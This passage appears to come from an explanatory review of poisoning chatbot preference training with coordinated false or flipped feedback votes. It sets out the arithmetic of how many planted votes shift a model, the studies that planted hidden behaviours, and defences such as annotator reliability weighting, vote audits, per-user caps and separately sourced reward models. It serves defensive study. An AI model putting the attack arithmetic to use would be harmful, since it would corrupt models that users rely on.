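These results are consistent with each other if the amount of hostile feedback needed depends on how much of the honest data bears on the behaviour the attacker wants. Suppose a chatbot's training set has 10,000 comparisons, of which 20 concern whether a certain mug is dishwasher-safe. Suppose also that all 20 favour the true answer, and that the model learns about this mug separately from everything else. An attacker could then make the model favour the false answer by adding 21 false comparisons. Flipping existing comparisons would take only 11, because each flip removes a true comparison as well as adding a false one.

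Now the designer collects 90,000 more comparisons. If the new comparisons have the same mix of subjects, 200 in total concern the mug, and the attacker has to add 201 or flip 101. If the new comparisons are all about other subjects, adding 21 or flipping 11 is still enough, although the false answers are a tenth as large a share of the data as before.

In the experiments where only the count mattered, the extra clean data probably resembled those other subjects. Ordinary text rarely contains a secret phrase, and general chatbot feedback has little bearing on an invented headline. Hillel and colleagues similarly explain that hostile examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback pushes it in unrelated ones. A fixed number of votes should be much less effective against something that honest users judge constantly, such as politeness.

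In real networks, training on one subject can affect what was learned about another, so unrelated training may still weaken an attack's effect. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, a planted behaviour slowly weakened. They didn't test whether it would survive all the later training stages of a commercial model.

An attacker who can only flip answers has an extra difficulty. If no honest comparison mentions a fictional animal, there is nothing about it to flip. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no set of K flips can reach a given target. Suppose that no single flip shifts the gradient by more than 1, and let μ be the greatest similarity between the directions of any two flips, from 0 to 1. Then K flips can't reach the target exactly if

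G² > K + μK(K − 1)

For ten flips, G has to exceed 10 if all the flips push in the same direction, but only about 4.4 if μ is 0.1. Varied comparisons therefore make a dataset harder to attack. A designer can calculate this only for a log-linear policy and a target she has thought of.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model of Dawid and Skene to DPO. Several annotators judge each pair of replies, choosing the first, the second or a tie. The method uses these votes to estimate the true answers and each annotator's reliability, which is her chance of being right, averaged over the three possible true answers.

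The method trains on the estimated true answers and drops the comparisons that it estimates to be ties. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight based on how far the reliable annotators agree. It adds up the reliabilities of the people who chose each reply, converts the totals to shares, and calculates s, which is 1 minus the entropy of those shares. The weight is

½ × (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

where λ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. With λ at 1, a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88. Suppose four annotators have a reliability of 0.9, and a fifth, who usually reverses her answers, has 0.1. If the fifth disagrees with the other four, the weight is still 0.84, so her vote hardly matters.

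When the annotators are evenly split, s is zero and the weight is still ½, so a false answer that wins its vote keeps at least half of its possible influence. Like other methods that infer reliability from agreement, this one depends on a reliable majority.

Huang and colleagues report that their method outperforms widely used training methods, but they designed it for inconsistent annotators, not for people trying to corrupt the model. It also needs several judgements of each comparison, which votes on private chats seldom provide. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), which tries to detect unreliable labellers without known answers, also relies on several judgements of each item. One of its datasets has 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, each judged by two ordinary labellers and two experts.

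Trim-K doesn't require information about who gave an answer, but for policies that aren't log-linear, Yang and colleagues have tested it only in small, preliminary experiments.

### Audits and caps

A designer who audits the finished model with ordinary tests is unlikely to find a narrow attack. The corrupted reward models of Baumgärtner and colleagues matched honest comparisons as often as the clean ones did, about 72% of the time on both datasets. In the voting experiments, general-ability scores also barely changed. To find the problem, the designer has to test the subject that was attacked, and may not know what it is.

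It is also hard to trace a fault in the model back to a person. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues note that companies train on a mixture of many annotators' work and judge the result on dozens of measures, so quality control differs from that of older annotation projects. The golden-question experiment with 90 annotators showed that such questions can identify more accurate annotators, but it did not show that the questions keep an attack out of the trained model.

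The designer can also check a random sample of the votes. Suppose an attacker needs 100 false votes. If the dataset has 10,000 votes, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false vote. If it has a million, the same 300 checks have a 3% chance, and the designer needs about 30,000 to get back to 95%. If the attacker needs the same number of false votes however large the dataset is, the number of checks has to grow in proportion to the dataset. If the designer recognises one vote as false, they can go on to check the rest of that user's record. False votes are easier to recognise when they concern a headline than when they concern a matter of taste.

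Capping each user's influence can limit an attack without anyone having to recognise false votes. If each account can contribute at most ten votes to a round of training, an attacker who needs 100 votes has to run at least ten accounts. A percentage cap gives much less protection in a large dataset. With a million votes, a cap of 0.1% would allow 1,000 from each account. Caps also discard votes from honest people who vote often, and they are only as strong as the company's defences against fake accounts. Neither Hillel and colleagues nor Baumgärtner and colleagues tested a cap, so the case for caps rests on arithmetic like this.

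### A reward model from a separate source

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested another defence, though only indirectly. They took replies from language models that had gone through the full attack and used a clean reward model to choose among them. Early in training, it rarely picked a reply with the attacker's message, even when the corrupted reward model would have chosen one. Once most of the replies contained the message, the clean reward model picked such replies too.

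The paper concludes that designers should train the reward model on trusted data, or at least on data from a different source than the fine-tuning examples, so that an attacker who corrupts one source can't influence the other. The experiment did not include training a language model this way from start to finish, so it can't show how much of the attack would have survived. Separate sources also help little if the same group can contribute to both.

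These researchers had less success finding the planted data. The attacker's replies closely resembled genuine ones in wording and meaning, and the paper concludes that filters would have trouble detecting them.

### What companies have disclosed

Hillel and colleagues used publicly downloadable models. They note that commercial systems may have proprietary safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate. Their results show what happens once hostile votes reach training, but not how many would reach it. They also contacted major providers about the attack.

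Some companies have partly described how they use feedback. OpenAI confirmed that it used people's ratings in its 2025 ChatGPT update, and Meta's researchers have published how they filtered feedback for BlenderBot 3x and Meta's AI assistant. The researchers tested those filters on the feedback Meta happened to receive, not on a planted campaign of 100 or 200 coordinated votes.
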